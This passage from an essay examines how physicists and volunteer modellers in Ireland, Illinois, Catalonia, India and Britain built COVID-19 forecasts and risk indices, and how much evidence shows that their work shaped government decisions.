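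Each further step magnifies the noise in daily counts, and another team that used raw counts sometimes got negative values of β. The Irish group avoided this by first fitting a smooth curve to the counts with a generalised additive model that allows for more scatter than random counting alone would produce.

To measure the uncertainty, the group drew 1,000 smooth curves consistent with the data. For each curve, it randomly chose values for the latent period, the incubation period and the other parameters from ranges based on reviews of the medical literature. It then used each curve and its parameter values to calculate a history of β and a projection.

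The model reproduces the smoothed case counts exactly because β can take a different value every day. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right. Expanded testing also looks like a rise in β unless the modellers adjust for it. The equations do not predict future values of β, so the group chose them itself and presented the results as scenarios.

Gleeson and colleagues compare two scenarios using data up to 11 November 2020. In one, the reproduction number stays at 0.9. In the other, it drops to 0.5 for three weeks and then rises to 1.4 on 2 December. The choice of scenario affects the projections far more than the uncertainty in all the other parameters. The 95% ranges assume that the chosen reproduction number is exactly right, so they are not ranges for the cases Ireland would actually have. They also calculated how 5,000 or 10,000 vaccinations a day would change the second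 scenario.

The group's job was to advise on policy, and it wrote technical notes for the emergency team. But Gleeson and colleagues don't give a schedule of updates or name any decision that a scenario changed, so there is less evidence of the group's effect than of its official role.

### Planning for patients

After the stay-at-home order, Pritzker set up a modelling group with teams from the University of Illinois, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago. A data company, Civis, supplied them with the state's health data. Goldenfeld recalls in the interview that the teams eventually predicted the numbers of hospital patients, intensive care patients and deaths in each of the state's 11 health regions. The governor's office received these predictions in a weekly document. Goldenfeld thought the teams were most useful in predicting whether an area would need extra hospital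 facilities in the winter.

The physicists' model, as Wong and colleagues describe it, uses deaths and occupied hospital beds and leaves out confirmed cases, because testing rates varied too much. It also replaces the constant rates of an SEIR model with realistic delays. Daily hospital admissions, for example, are

h(t) = p ∫ K(τ) σ(t − τ) dτ

where σ(t − τ) is the number of people who developed symptoms τ days earlier, p is the share of them who ever need hospital, and K(τ) describes how long they take to get there. With a constant rate, the most likely delay would always be zero, although patients often get worse only after several days. Similar equations move patients into intensive care and out of hospital, and the number of occupied beds is the difference between arrivals and departures. The Italian ventilator estimate, by contrast, had multiplied a forecast of cases by an assumed percentage.

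The model is less reliable as a description of what happens inside a hospital. For instance, it assumes that all hospital deaths occur in intensive care, and the fitted chance of dying there compensates for the error. Wong and colleagues warn against giving such values a real-world meaning.

In September 2020, the Germans Trias i Pujol hospital near Barcelona asked the Catalan physicists for help in deciding whether to open more beds or hire more staff, according to El Periódico. Villanueva and colleagues explain that hospitals prefer to have two weeks' notice before they change shifts, open new areas and postpone non-urgent work. Patients typically enter hospital two to ten days after their case appears in the records, so reported cases alone often give too little warning. The newspaper says that the hospital used the group's forecasts in its planning, but gives no example of beds opened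 or staff hired as a result.

In India, the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran an SEIR-type model for a large city. Deva, Shingi and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models*, write that the model forecast cases "to inform capacity and policy decisions". They do not name the city, but thank Mumbai's municipal corporation for its support and the government's Smart Cities Mission for early impetus. The model splits patients into those who will recover and those who will die, with a separate average delay for each group.

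This split caused trouble in calibration, because a higher death rate with a longer delay looks the same as a lower death rate with a shorter one. While an outbreak grows at the rate g, daily deaths are proportional to

P / (1 + g T)

where P is the share of patients who die and T is the average time to death. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, a share of 2% with a delay of 10 days gives 1%, and so does a share of 3% with a delay of 20 days. Both versions fit the early deaths, but the second eventually gives half as many deaths again from the same number of patients.

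Deva and colleagues solved this by fixing the incubation period, the infectious period and the time to death, which modellers can take from medical studies or patient records. That narrowed the estimates considerably. But they tested the method on simulated data, where they could fix these parameters at their true values, which a city would not know exactly. They do not describe a decision based on the forecasts or say how often the city received them.

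### Judging measures in force

In March 2020, as Spain went into lockdown, the European Commission asked the Catalan group for regular reports on the epidemic. El Periódico describes the reports as weekly, while a university statement of 27 March describes a report updated every day (UPC, 2020). By 10 March 2021 the series had reached number 202, an average of about four a week. *Analysis and prediction of COVID-19 for EU-EFTA-UK and other countries* (Català, Cardona and colleagues, 2021), the 202nd report, contains graphs, risk indicators and forecasts up to five days ahead for each country.

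One purpose of the reports was to let readers evaluate "the quality of control measures" in each country. If a country's growth rate fell faster than in other countries, its control measures were presumably better. The group warned that a measure takes about 7–14 days to show in the data, and it did not claim that its model could identify causes. The dispute over the German contact ban showed that a slowdown after a measure is weak evidence that the measure caused it.

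The report of 10 March 2021 looked at another possible cause, the weather. Cases were falling by about 7% a day in Spain and Portugal, where spring warming had begun. But they were rising at nearly the same rate in Greece and Finland, so the group could not confirm an effect of temperature or sunlight.

The Commission funded the reports, but each carried a disclaimer that the Commission did not necessarily share its conclusions. The contract shows that the Commission wanted the information, but it does not show that the reports changed any policy.

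The Illinois physicists made a much bolder claim at the governor's press conference on 23 April 2020, where Maslov said that deaths in the state would probably have been 20 times higher without the stay-at-home order and social distancing, according to ABC 7 Chicago's *Goldenfeld and Maslov at Pritzker's COVID-19 press conference* (2020). At the doubling time of mid-March, unchecked growth produces a 20-fold increase in ten days, so the figure depends heavily on the date chosen for the comparison. The baseline was also no distancing at all, although many people would have stayed at home without an order.

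Wong and colleagues offer better evidence that behaviour changed. They used their model to estimate the date and size of a single fall in transmission, without using the start date of the restrictions as an input, and the result closely matched the fall in mobility recorded by Google and the data company Unacast. This still does not separate the effect of the order from that of voluntary caution. Pritzker nevertheless extended the order through May on the basis of the models, so in this case the modellers' judgement directly affected policy.

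### Explaining the outbreak to the public

Pritzker also used the models to explain the extension. The models put the peak in deaths between late April and early May, whereas an earlier forecast had put it in mid-April. Free Spirit Media's *Gov. Pritzker Announces Extended Stay-At-Home Order to May 30* quotes him as saying, "I guarantee the model we are sharing will change in the coming days." Soon afterwards, in The Roe Conn Show's *COVID-19 Will Not Peak in Illinois Until Mid-June* (2020), Goldenfeld and Maslov told a radio audience that cases would not peak until mid-June. Deaths normally peak after cases, so this moved the expected peak in deaths back by well over a month.

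Goldenfeld recalled that he and Maslov received threats because of the publicity, probably after their television appearance, and that the police kept a closer watch on their homes for a while. Other people tried to get the university to dismiss them.

The Catalan group gave the public an index of resurgence risk to follow instead of a date. The index is the number of cases reported per 100,000 people in the last 14 days, multiplied by an estimate of the reproduction number. To get that estimate, the group smooths the daily counts and divides the new cases over three days by those over the three-day period five days earlier. BIOCOM-SC (2020) explains in a September guide that a score above 100 means a high risk and one above 200 a very high risk, at which health services can no longer control the outbreak by following up individual cases.

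El Periódico reports that Catalonia, the Balearic Islands and other Spanish regions adopted the index. On 23 April 2021 Catalonia's score was 267 and falling. The index is easy to update and does not require a long forecast, but the same score can describe very different situations. A region with 300 cases per 100,000 and a reproduction number of 0.8 scores 240, the same as a region with 120 cases per 100,000 and a reproduction number of 2, where cases are doubling every five days.

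### Advice only in print

Many more papers were aimed at governments, but there is no evidence that a government used them. *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19* (2020) fits growth curves to data from several countries and suggests that such methods "could help pandemic experts" choose measures. Its Gompertz fits for Italy, Spain and the United States all have an R² above 0.999, but curves that fit past data this well often forecast badly.

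*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) gives more careful advice. It works out how to use an intervention of limited duration to make the peak of an SIR epidemic as low as possible. It also explains that if even the lowest possible peak exceeds hospital capacity, minimising the peak may not minimise the total time patients spend without adequate care, and that a government might prefer to delay the peak while hospitals expand. *Data-Driven Methods for Present and Future Pandemics* (Alamo, Reina and colleagues, 2021) surveys such methods from control engineering, including ways to time restrictions and distribute tests or vaccines. Papers like these may have influenced officials indirectly, but the advice in them is not enough to show that they did.

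### Outsiders in epidemiology

Epidemiologists such as Gog complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known results, and Dowdy objected to forecasts more than a few weeks ahead. Specialists can easily criticise the Italian SIRD forecast for its 28-day infectious period and its single date for the peak.

The criticism fits other groups less well. The Göttingen physicists published scenarios, and Castro and colleagues gave probabilities. The Catalan group had worked on tuberculosis and malaria since about 2010. Its members told El Periódico that they could help epidemiologists but not do their job, and they declined to say which measures a government should choose. They also worked closely with health staff. For example, Catala, Coma and colleagues worked with the Catalan Health Institute to monitor local outbreaks among 7.67 million people (*Risk Diagrams Based on Primary Care Electronic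 Medical Records*, 2021).

Goldenfeld described the physicists' early work in Illinois as "quick and dirty". They checked it against the results of two other modelling teams because there was no time for peer review. He later said that the teams in the governor's group with a stronger epidemiological focus studied how the disease affected different ethnic groups, which the physicists were not equipped to do.

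Britain organised outside help on a much larger scale. In March 2020 the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, launched Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), a call for volunteers to support the country's overstretched epidemic modellers. *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, 2022) reports about 2,000 responses, from individuals and whole research teams. The initiative had no budget. Its first priority was to place volunteers in existing groups, where they adapted and sped up computer code. This work added up to more than 15 person-years, and much of it required no experience in epidemiology.

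RAMP also reviewed preprints, some at the request of SPI-M, the modelling group that advised the government. The existing groups could not take on all the volunteers, so some volunteers wrote new models instead. These included PyRoss, an open-source program from Cambridge for compartmental models, and JUNE, which physicists in Durham wrote to simulate individual people in Britain. Software engineers tested and rewrote older programs, including the Imperial College model CovidSim.

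The organisers conclude that Britain could mobilise thousands of qualified volunteers within days in an emergency, provided that someone coordinated them. They ran the initiative, so they are not neutral, but part of their case has some outside support. UKRI's *RAMP Continuity Network*, a record kept by the public research funder, notes that members of SPI-M said publicly that the preprint reviews were valuable. It also states that nobody can identify outcomes specific to RAMP, because the Royal Society combined several strands of work in its advice to government. There is therefore much better evidence that outsiders added capacity than that RAMP changed any particular decision.
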